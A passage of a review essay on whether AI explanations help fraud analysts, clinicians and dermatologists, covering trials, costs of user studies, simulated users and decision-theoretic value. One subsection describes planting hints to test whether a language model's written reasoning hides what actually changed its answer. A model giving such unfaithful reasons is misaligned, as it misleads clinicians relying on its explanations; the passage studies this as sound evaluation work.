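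Martin and colleagues also see the match with the human results as early evidence that researchers could use simulated analysts to choose explanations before recruiting real analysts, though they say simulations should not replace tests with users. The evidence from this match is weak, because a simulation too imprecise to detect any difference will match every study that found none. On individual orders, the simulated analyst predicted the real analysts' decisions about as well as the model's score did. A better check would be whether the simulation can pick out in advance an explanation that clearly helps people.

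Amarasinghe and colleagues' interviews with the three analysts suggest another reason. One analyst used explanations as pointers to data worth checking, another stopped using them when they didn't make sense, and the third read them carefully and double-checked them. At least some of the extra time therefore went on checking the explanations, which could be worthwhile if they are often right about things the analyst would have missed.

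The analysts also wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on past orders and whether its reasons matched their team's usual practice. One asked for all the important facts in a single window, to avoid scrolling through the full order. A retailer could test that layout without any new method for computing explanations.

### What three analysts can and cannot show

The three participants were the only analysts at the retailer available for this work, so the sample is as complete as it could be for a decision about that team. The researchers still found the slowdown after adjusting for differences between the three. Even with that adjustment, three people are too few to show how analysts elsewhere would respond, or whether beginners benefit more than experts.

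The order of the groups is a more serious problem. The analysts saw data alone first, then the score, and then the explanations, with SHAP before the other methods and the placebos last. The share of orders they approved rose from 71.7% with data alone to more than 85% with the placebos. They may have caught less fraud in the later groups because they were learning, getting tired or settling into a habit, so the table doesn't show that explanations made them miss it.

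The order could also have exaggerated the delay with SHAP. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the placebos. If so, some of the delay might disappear after a few weeks of use. Varying the order of the groups across analysts would have helped to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of its place in the sequence.

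Finding no significant difference in dollar regret also does not rule out a sizeable effect. Martin and colleagues recalculated regret as 9.2% with the score alone (90% interval 6.8% to 11.2%) and 9.7% with SHAP (7.8% to 11.6%). If the two groups are treated as independent, SHAP could have lowered regret by up to about 2.4 points or raised it by up to about 3.4. A fall of 2.4 points would remove a quarter of the losses.

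Such a change would matter far more than the lost time. With $100 orders and the paper's cost figures, one point of regret is worth $3.40 per order reviewed. At $40 an hour, 16 seconds of an analyst's time costs 18 cents. The experiment is good evidence of a small loss of time, but it doesn't rule out a much larger benefit or harm. The score alone is still the sensible default for a retailer that has to choose now, since nothing in the results justifies even that small loss.

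Each group also reviewed different orders, so some groups may have had harder ones. If the retailer's model had decided alone, its regret would have been 16.4% on the orders that analysts reviewed with LIME, compared with 10.2% on those reviewed with TreeInterpreter. LIME's poor result may therefore be due more to the orders than to LIME itself.

All of these results are about short lists of feature attributions. They don't show how analysts would use a counterfactual, a similar past order or an explanation written by a language model.

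### What a test in live use would add

In both fraud experiments, the analysts reviewed past orders, so their decisions had no real consequences. One analyst told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the work was much less stressful than usual because there were far fewer orders to review in the time available. In normal work, managers also change analysts' priorities. Speed might matter more on Black Friday, for instance, and an analyst under that pressure could skip the explanation or rely on it more.

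In live work, analysts also get regular feedback on how well they are doing and which orders they got wrong, which they did not get in the experiment. This feedback could teach them when an explanation is worth reading, or it could equally teach them that explanations never are. In the second case, the delay would shrink, along with any possible benefit.

A live trial could be fairly simple. Software would randomly assign each order entering the review queue to appear with the score alone or with the score and an explanation. Analysts would see both versions throughout, so the results would not depend on which version came first. However, an analyst who learns something from the explanations may also use it on orders shown without them. Switching versions by the week, in a random sequence, would reduce this carry-over but require a longer trial.

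Live use would also provide many more cases. Based on the uncertainty in the second experiment, each group would need about 10,000 orders for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in regret at the study's 10% significance level. The retailer's data contain 231,362 orders from eight weeks in 2019, about 34,000 of them with scores in the review range. At that rate, a trial with two groups would take around five weeks. A hospital department with a few relevant patients a day would need far longer. The cost of such studies is one of the main objections to requiring them.

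Outcomes are harder to measure in live work than in a replay. The retailer eventually learns that it approved a fraudulent order when the cardholder disputes the charge, but it may never learn whether a customer whose order it blocked was honest. If explanations led analysts to block more orders, the retailer could mistake lost customers for prevented fraud. To avoid this, senior analysts could investigate a random sample of blocked orders from both groups, for example by contacting the customers, as they already do with escalated orders.

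## How explanations can make decisions worse

In the second fraud experiment, explanations slowed analysts somewhat and did not clearly improve their decisions. Explanations can also do more serious harm, in at least five ways.

| Route to harm | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | A doctor reads plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis and stops looking for another |
| Confidence without accuracy | An analyst is right no more often than before but asks for a second opinion less often |
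| Lost time | Each case takes longer, so staff review fewer cases or rush the last ones |
| Attention on the wrong evidence | A heat map draws a radiologist to a harmless shadow, and she misses a tumour elsewhere |
| False assurance | Managers know that a doctor reads every explanation, so they drop other checks on the model |

Several experiments have tested whether explanations lead people to accept wrong advice, but the worry about managers is mostly an inference from those experiments.

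### Accepting advice whether or not it is right

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the people and the best team. Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, in studies on three datasets.

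Working with the AI improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

Some arithmetic shows how the same behaviour could have looked like a benefit in the earlier studies. Suppose a credit officer can only approve or refuse. If she rejects right advice she is wrong, and if she rejects wrong advice she is right. Her accuracy is therefore

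accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

where *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, *r* is how often she accepts right advice, and *w* is how often she accepts wrong advice. If explanations raise *r* and *w* by the same amount *d*, her accuracy changes by *d* × (2*a* − 1). That is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

In this invented example, the AI is right about 80 of 100 applicants:

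| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 75% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 73 | 79 |
| AI mistakes she lets through | 15 | 17 |

Her accuracy rises by six points, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad. She would have made 80 correct decisions by following the AI every time. If a trial reported only overall accuracy, the explanations would appear to be a success.

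By the same formula, extra acceptance can do harm when *a* is low. A model that is right about 80% of all patients may be wrong about nearly everyone in a smaller group, as the pneumonia model might have been about asthmatics. For those patients, *a* is close to zero, and each extra point of acceptance lowers accuracy by almost a point.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model like that. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part online.

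Each clinician reviewed nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For every case, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) each were to be a cause. According to The Hospitalist, the first two cases came without AI, the next six with it, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

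Researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only an AI model's predictions and 226 to see heat maps as well. Three of the six AI cases came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. The biased models' heat maps marked parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the illness, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80.

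| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline (points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | | |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

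The baseline has its own interval, from 68.3% to 77.8%. The other accuracy figures come from adding each change to 73.0%.

The biased models made clinicians much less accurate, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce that harm. Clinicians who saw the heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw only the biased predictions, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may therefore have had no effect, done slight harm, or recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Even a 7.2-point recovery would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without any AI.

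Without heat maps, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed an illness the patient did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the faulty explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice them.

The trial is strong evidence that a biased model can mislead clinicians even when they have explanations, but it is not evidence that the explanations made their decisions worse. Clinicians were slightly more accurate with heat maps under both kinds of model, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the heat maps had simply made clinicians accept more advice, as explanations did in Bansal and colleagues' studies, accuracy with the biased models should have fallen further with heat maps than without them.

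The faults may also not have been obvious to the participants. Malcom and Smith write that the explanations "explicitly highlighted" irrelevant information, but a coloured patch over a bone shows only where the model found something useful. To recognise the bias, a doctor would have to know that low bone density is a sign of age and then guess that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. A sentence such as "risk raised because the patient is over 80" would be a much clearer warning, but the trial did not test one. The Hospitalist also lists as a limitation that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better than these participants.

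The study was an online survey rather than a test on a hospital ward, and the participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the change from baseline. Neither would bias the comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps, because the researchers assigned those groups at random.

### Dermatologists and explained diagnoses

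*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) did find that dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations than with the AI's prediction alone. Seventy-six dermatologists each judged 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half naevi (harmless moles). They first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis, and at least two weeks later saw them again, in the same order, with an explanation added. The explanation named features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and outlined where the AI had found them.

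The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and naevi, was 79.9% with the AI alone (95% interval 77.0% to 82.6%) and 82.7% with explanations (80.3% to 85.0%). The difference was statistically significant (*P* = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change.

With 16 images, one more correct diagnosis adds 6.25 points, so the average gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. The split between those who improved and those who got worse is also weaker evidence of an effect than the *P*-value. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about 8% of the time.

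In the online part of the study, 51 dermatologists improved from 77.8% to 81.0%, which was significant. In the onsite part, 25 improved from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not (*P* = 0.31). The onsite result doesn't confirm the online one, but it doesn't contradict it either, because the gains are similar in size.

A more serious problem is that everyone saw the AI-only version first, when half the group should have started with explanations. Some of the gain could come from looking at the lesions a second time or from practice with the system. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the first phase may have affected the second, and cite research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. This makes it less likely that the dermatologists remembered particular lesions, but they could still have become better at the task.

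Even if the explanations did cause the gain, it may come partly from dermatologists agreeing with the AI more often. Agreement rose from 85.5% to 87.4% in the cases the researchers analysed for eye movements. The AI's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the collection the images came from, higher than the dermatologists' in either phase. Moving closer to the AI would therefore tend to raise their scores, as it did for the credit officer.

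Patients would still benefit from this extra agreement as long as the AI was more accurate than their doctors. But the AI's balanced accuracy was only 76.9% on images from a clinic that had supplied no training data, so the extra agreement would be worth less there. The researchers found no significant difference in eye movements between the phases in cases where the AI was wrong. Comparing how often dermatologists accepted the wrong diagnosis would have been more useful.

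The dermatology result and the *JAMA* trial are compatible. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians heat maps from models designed to be badly wrong, while Chanda and colleagues gave specialists familiar diagnostic terms from a fairly accurate model. Presentation may have mattered too. An earlier dermatology study led by Chanda showed participants every explanation the AI generated, including low-confidence ones, and the gain was not significant. The 2025 study showed only the explanation with the highest confidence. But it also used a more accurate AI and gave participants fewer tasks, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

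Half the lesions in the 2025 study were melanomas, but most lesions in an ordinary clinic are harmless. The dermatologists also had no information about the patients. Chanda and colleagues call for prospective studies in real clinics before anyone treats the benefit as established.

### What reviews count as a benefit

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people, nearly always clinicians, evaluated explanations of medical images. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome directly.

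| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results on decisions don't show how often the explanations themselves helped. The review accepts studies that compared explained AI with either AI without explanations or no AI at all. When the baseline is no AI, the prediction alone could be responsible for a gain, as in the Prescience study. The review's main text doesn't report how many of the 23 studies included an AI-only comparison.

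Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. Working alone, the surgeons were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues list the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the improvements. But 5.2 of those 6 points came with the prediction alone, and the 0.8 points that the heat map added were not statistically significant.

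The six studies of wrong advice address harm most directly, and five of them had 16 or fewer clinicians. Both positive results came from designs meant to make clinicians compare alternatives. Cabitza and colleagues showed 16 clinicians similar past cases in one study and gave ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis in the other.

The negative results came from Bergomi and colleagues and from Rezaeian and colleagues. In the Bergomi study, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions. That rate is worrying, but it can't be attributed to the explanations, because the clinicians might have followed the AI just as often without them.

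Rezaeian and colleagues provide better evidence that explanations can do harm. In their study, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasing amounts of detail about the AI's output, including maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest AI-only display, and they found the extra detail harder to understand.

A much larger study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists reading mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numbers, did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this study out of their totals because researchers had made the explanations by hand, but that matters little for whether radiologists can use a heat map to catch a mistake.

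*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, in imaging and other areas. Of the 53 that dealt with explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty, 38 reported better interpretability and accuracy. Twenty-two found that the format mattered, because some styles added mental effort or led to over-reliance. The two groups overlap, so a study could report both a benefit and a harm. The 53 studies also include some on confidence scores, which show a doctor the model's level of confidence without giving reasons for its output.

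### Confidence, time and attention

Fraud analysts became more confident with two of the three explanation methods without making better decisions. Ud Din and colleagues describe a similar result from a study by Gallée and colleagues, in which six clinicians became more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. Unwarranted confidence harms a patient only if it changes what somebody does, for example by leading a doctor to skip a second scan. The fraud analysts' extra confidence did not lead them to escalate fewer orders.

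Some explanations slow people down much more than others. When the dermatologists agreed with the AI, their eyes rested on an average of 16.7 points per image with explanations and 14.2 without. Each pause lasted about 0.3 seconds, so the extra looking took less than a second. When they disagreed with the AI, the extra looking took about a second. The delay with SHAP in the fraud experiment was much longer, at ten seconds or more.

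The evidence that explanations misdirect attention is weaker. In a study by Jin and colleagues, when explanations led neurosurgeons to change their minds, 31% of the changes were wrong. In a study by Gulum and colleagues, ten radiologists gave heat maps of prostate scans poor ratings, mainly because the maps marked the wrong places. The radiologists noticed the fault, so their ratings don't show that a map led anyone to miss a tumour.

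An explanation could also fail to draw attention when a doctor needs it most. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), doctors in a simulated intensive care unit had to prescribe fluids and drugs to support blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI advice they received was sometimes unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

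Explanations can give false assurance. A hospital might record "a clinician reviews the AI's explanation" as its protection against a faulty model. Half of the clinicians in the *JAMA* trial saw explanations, and the biased models still lowered their accuracy by nine points. A hospital that relied on this review instead of testing the model might never find the fault.

Comparing predicted and actual pneumonia in patients over and under 80 would have exposed the age bias, and Jabbour recommends checking models for biased behaviour before use. None of these experiments studied managers, so we can only guess how often explanations lead hospitals to skip such checks.

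### Written reasons from language models

A language model can explain its answer in sentences, so a doctor can read "the patient is over 80" instead of inferring it from a patch of colour on a heat map. But the reasons it gives may not accurately reflect what determined its answer.

Researchers can plant a hint to test whether a model's written reasoning includes what changed its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice medical question, then ask it again with an addition, such as a note that a senior colleague suspects option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the note. If it gives only medical grounds for C, it has left out the probable cause of the change.

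Suppose 50 of 200 answers switch to the hinted option, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 20 of those 50 cases, or 40%. Because the model's answers can vary between runs, researchers also need to ask the questions again without the hint. If 10 answers would have switched anyway, the hint caused only about 40 of the changes, and the reasoning was less misleading than the 40% rate suggests.

The test covers only the influences researchers think to plant. A model might always mention a colleague's note but never the patient's age. A hospital could check for that by changing the age in the case notes from 79 to 81 and, if the diagnosis changes, seeing whether the model's reasons mention age.

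Even faithful explanations could make doctors too ready to accept an AI's advice. Fluent prose might have this effect more than a bar chart would, because it resembles the argument of a well-informed colleague. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how doctors respond to the reasons behind a conversational AI's diagnoses, but it varied the layout of the reasons rather than their fluency.

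Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 cases of lung disease, choosing from three possible answers. They had up to 90 seconds with the patient's notes before they saw the AI's diagnosis and its explanation. The explanation took one of four forms, and the researchers varied how often the AI gave wrong advice.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Time per case | Mental effort | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
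| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93.0 s | 6.87 | 4.05 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 105.7 s | 8.35 | 3.53 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88.2 s | 7.34 | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 91.7 s | 7.92 | 4.17 |

The format of the explanations significantly affected time, effort and trust, but not accuracy. Doctors trusted highlighted text most. It was also the most popular format, with eight of the 22 votes, partly because doctors knew it from other conversational AI. Doctors trusted tables least but were about as accurate when they used them.

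The study can't show whether the explanations caused over-reliance, because no group saw the AI's answer without one. The cases may also have been too easy, and harder ones might have produced a different result. Each format accounts for 220 decisions, so the gap between the best and worst accuracy is about four decisions. When the AI was less reliable, accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.5%, so the doctors seldom followed its mistakes. Their trust fell much further, from 4.66 to 2.72, which shows that they noticed them.

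The timings suggest that slower decisions are not always worse. Doctors using the decision tree took 107 seconds per case when the AI was less reliable, compared with 79 seconds when it was more reliable. With the table, the time rose only from 85 to 91 seconds. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors may have spent the extra time checking doubtful advice. If the decision tree prompts doctors to check when they should, the delay is worthwhile, but these cases were too easy to show whether checking prevented any mistakes.

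### Harm in experiments and harm in use

The evidence for these harms comes from experiments, mostly with past or simulated cases. The experiments show that explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice and that detailed explanations can lower accuracy. They do not document patients receiving the wrong treatment because of an explanation.

Ud Din and colleagues found four studies of explanations in real or near-real clinical work. In one, Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians an AI's predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays of patients with suspected COVID-19 pneumonia. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. Liu and colleagues reported better diagnosis of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. In Bashir and colleagues' study of fetal scans, 46 clinicians at six hospitals found the explanations useful in about three-quarters of cases.

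These results are more reassuring than the *JAMA* trial, but they provide little evidence about safety. Ud Din and colleagues note that the research they reviewed measured what clinicians thought or did and almost never what happened to patients. It also did not follow clinicians over time, so it can't show whether they learn when to trust explanations or gradually stop reading them.

Harm of this kind would be hard to trace in ordinary use. If a doctor follows a biased model and misses a case of heart failure, the patient's record may contain the model's advice and the doctor's wrong diagnosis. It can't show what the doctor would have decided given the same advice without an explanation. Investigating one case might establish that the model was wrong, but only a comparison between groups with and without explanations can show what the explanation contributed.

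### A ban or a test for each use

The mixed results don't justify banning explanations. Without them, clinicians in the *JAMA* trial would have seen only the biased predictions, and their accuracy would probably have been no better. Dermatologists working without explanations could also have lost a small but worthwhile improvement in spotting melanoma.

These findings don't justify adding explanations to every system either. The clinicians in Rezaeian and colleagues' study would have done better with the AI output alone. An explanation's effect seems to depend on its type, the reader's expertise and how often the model is wrong about the patients concerned. Since nobody can yet predict the effect from these factors, the reasonable course is to test each explanation in its proposed use. A hospital that finds a heat map harmful can then drop it and keep the explanations that help.

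The test should separately report results for right and wrong advice. If the AI's mistakes are rare, researchers may have to introduce some deliberately, as Jabbour and colleagues did. They can do this safely with past cases but not with patients awaiting treatment.

Researchers can also deliberately give people bad explanations, as a kind of placebo. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations of an AI's insulin doses so that each fact about the patient appeared with another fact's contribution. Experts checked that none of the shuffled versions happened to make medical sense. Clinicians then chose doses for ten cases with the AI's advice and these explanations, without knowing that the explanations were wrong.

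A test has to be large to detect moderate harm. The *JAMA* trial included 457 clinicians, but its confidence interval for the effect of adding heat maps to biased predictions was ten percentage points wide. Halving that width would take roughly 1,800 clinicians judging the same number of cases each, or fewer clinicians judging many more cases each.

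## Practitioners' objections about cost, scarce experts and delay

Practitioners can accept that explanations need testing and still object that their own organisations can't do it, because experts are scarce, models change too quickly or patients can't wait. Few hospitals, for example, could recruit 1,800 clinicians to test one heat-map explanation.

### Scarce experts

The people best qualified to test an explanation are usually the busy professionals whose workload the AI is meant to reduce. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews many studies in which practitioners complain that good domain experts are expensive and seldom available. It cites research from 2025 in which companies' responsible-AI teams tried to recruit experts to help evaluate models but failed because the timelines did not match and there was too little money for recruitment.

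Researchers face similar limits. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), specialists in AI safety and ethics ranked lack of time as the greatest barrier to research with people, ahead of funding and access to participants. One had a fully developed proposal for a study of how people interact with AI, but lost a major grant and couldn't cover the estimated $300,000 cost. Another feared that colleagues would dismiss such studies as "woman" research. Pičulin and colleagues want the AI community to value good user studies more highly, which would help counter that dismissal but wouldn't fund the studies.

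Money doesn't always solve recruitment problems either. For *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), researchers approached specialists who score sleep recordings. Many declined, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that the study would make their expertise public. Eight took part, and their most common motive was to improve sleep diagnostics. The specialists who declined might have been more suspicious of the AI's explanations.

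These costs affect when teams run tests. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that teams usually don't pay for a user study until they have a late prototype. By then, acting on a bad result is expensive.

The objection is strongest for outside researchers, who have to persuade strangers to take part. A bank or hospital that plans to use an explanation already employs the people who will read it. The three analysts in the fraud experiments were the retailer's whole team, and they made 3,500 decisions in the second experiment alone. Taking part was still a burden. Chen and Talwalkar recall in the AIhub article about their group's studies that the analysts had to take time from their regular work.

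Some teams also have more access to expertise than their testing suggests. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of 34 respondents had compared explanations with expert knowledge, but only four had run a user study. If those 15 consulted actual experts, they could have asked those experts to decide a few dozen cases with and without the explanation.

### What a test costs

The number of cases depends mostly on how small a change the test has to detect. If accuracy is *p*₁ without the explanation and *p*₂ with it, each group needs about

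cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size. For a rise from 80% to 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 cases.

In the second fraud experiment, reviewing an order took 51 seconds on average with the score alone and 67 seconds with SHAP explanations. The table compares this task with a diagnosis that takes an hour.

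| Rise in accuracy | Cases per group | Fraud orders, both groups | One-hour diagnoses, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | 200 | 7 hours | 400 hours |
| 80% to 85% | 900 | 30 hours | 1,800 hours |
| 80% to 82% | 6,000 | 200 hours | 12,000 hours |

For the retailer, 30 hours is a small amount of time. About 22 of them are the analysts' own time, roughly a working day each, and the other eight come from the ten minutes that the study added for every escalated order. At ten extra seconds an order, reading SHAP explanations in normal work would take the team about 12 hours a week. If the test led the retailer to drop the explanations, the team would recover the 30 hours within three weeks.

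But the retailer cares more about lost money than about accuracy, and detecting a one-point change in dollar regret would take about 10,000 orders per group. Replaying those orders would take 330 hours. In a live trial, analysts would have to review the orders anyway, so the trial would add only about 28 hours of reading.

For the diagnosis, however, a specialist would need most of a working year to work through 1,800 hours of cases. At an assumed $200 an hour, her time would cost $360,000. If the hospital sees only two patients a week with the condition, collecting 1,800 new cases would take about 17 years.

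A better study design can reduce the doctors' time needed. If different doctors judge the same cases with and without the explanation, both groups get the same mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose the explanation changes 10% of decisions from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. About 470 cases with two judgements each would then be enough, taking 940 hours instead of 1,800.

Differences between doctors push the cost the other way. When each doctor works in only one group, the number of cases has to rise by a factor of

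1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of cases per doctor and ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that comes from differences between doctors. With 50 cases each and a ρ of just 0.02, the factor is 1.98, so the trial nearly doubles in size. Having every doctor work both with and without explanations avoids much of this increase.

### Choosing what to test

A team can avoid wasting experts' time by first writing down what a reader should do with each piece of information. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about realistic scenarios, such as choosing a drug dose with an AI's advice. From about 17 hours of interviews, they catalogued 12 kinds of information and 60 actions people would take with that information, such as calling a pharmacist or requesting an audit.

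One doctor, asked what they would do after seeing which variables the model had used, said, "I think I would trust the application more." Mansi and colleagues count that as an action because it is a change of belief. A hospital should be wary of an explanation whose only expected effect is more trust, since more trust helps only when the model's advice is right.

Chen and Talwalkar recommend a three-step workflow for the testing itself:

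1. Define a concrete use together with people who know the work.
2. Choose explanations that suit it, and include alternatives that do not explain the model at all.
3. Compare them, starting with cheap and rough tests and finishing with real users.

They tried this on matching papers to conference reviewers, using a simplified task and stand-in participants. Most people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods found them helpful, yet they made significantly worse matches. Highlighting similar sentences in the paper and the reviewer's profile led to better matches than either those methods or no highlights. The researchers learned this before asking any conference organiser for time, but they still have to show that the result holds in real peer review.

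An even cheaper test replaces participants with simulated users, as Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They build a set of questions, each pairing everything a participant would see with the correct answer. They then train a separate model on those questions for each kind of explanation, and test each model on new questions. If one model does much better than another, its kind of explanation contains more information about the answer.

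The table shows some of their results beside those of real people. The figures for people predicting a model's output come from students in Hase and Bansal's study. The other figures for people come from online workers, with 20 workers for each kind of information.

| Task | Information | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
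| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Say whether raising one input would raise the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Detect a fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | No explanation | 67% | 41% |

Large differences between simulated users matched large differences between people. The best method also depended on the task, so a bank that chose its method by popularity could easily choose the wrong one. LIME was much better than SHAP for judging the effect of an input but much worse for finding a fault in the data.

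However, the simulated scores don't predict how well people will do. With SHAP, software found the data fault every time, while people found it only two-thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues also warn that small differences between simulated users may not carry over to people.

Testing with a simulated user can also rule out an explanation that would help people. The simulation measures only whether an explanation contains information that predicts the answer, so it misses the benefit of one that prompts a tired doctor to look again at the X-ray. The method is therefore better for choosing among ten candidates than for deciding whether to test the one that remains with people.

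Simulation can also suggest new designs. Martin and colleagues hid the 112 facts about each order from their simulated fraud analyst, leaving only the risk score and the explanation's six facts. The simulated analyst's dollar regret rose only from 7.1% to 7.2% with TreeInterpreter, but from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. A much shorter screen might save real analysts a lot of time, but they said in interviews that nearly every fact matters somewhat when an order is legitimate. Only a test with them could show whether they would accept the shorter screen.

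### Calculating how much room there is to improve

An explanation can't help much with a task that people already do as well as the information allows. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to estimate the room for improvement before anyone runs a trial. They describe a task by its possible states, the possible actions, a score for each combination of state and action, and how common each state is.

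In one medical example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Leaving the patient alone always scores 0.5.

The method then imagines an ideal user who knows exactly how the available information relates to the disease and always picks the action with the best expected score. That user's average score is

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) | V ] ]

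where V is the information available, *a* the action, *s* the patient's true state and *u* the score. With no information about individual patients, the ideal user can only apply the best fixed rule to everyone.

Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. These numbers are invented.

| Who decides | Biopsies | Biopsied patients with the disease | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal user with no patient data | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
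| Doctors without the explanation | 40 | 26 | 0.56 |
| Ideal user with the patient data | 40 | 32 | 0.62 |

Guo and colleagues define three values:

- The theoretic value is what the patient data are worth to an ideal user, here 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12.
- The human-complementary value is what the data could add to the doctors' existing judgement, here 0.62 − 0.56 = 0.06. To calculate it, the method gives an ideal user nothing but the doctors' decisions and compares that score with the ideal score from the patient data.
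- The behavioural value is what the explanation actually changes when researchers show it to a randomly chosen group of doctors. If their average rises from 0.56 to 0.58, it is 0.02, or a third of what was available.

The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation. Software computes the explanation from the patient data and the model's prediction, so it adds no information for someone who has both. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal user with both gains nothing from it. Real doctors can gain because they overlook things, and a good explanation may help them use information they already had. But nobody with the same information can be expected to average more than 0.62.

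In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends that developers check an explanation's theoretic value first, then its human-complementary value, and run a trial only if both are high. They should then compare the trial's result with those two values. A gain of 0.02, for example, is disappointing if 0.06 was possible but impressive if the limit was 0.025.

To see whether the method could explain past results, Guo and colleagues re-analysed two experiments. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. In the other, which was part of Bansal and colleagues' work, participants judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive.

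| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlighted words | +10 | +7 to +13 |
| | Similar reviews | +8 | +4 to +11 |
| | Randomly highlighted words | +7 | +3 to +10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | |

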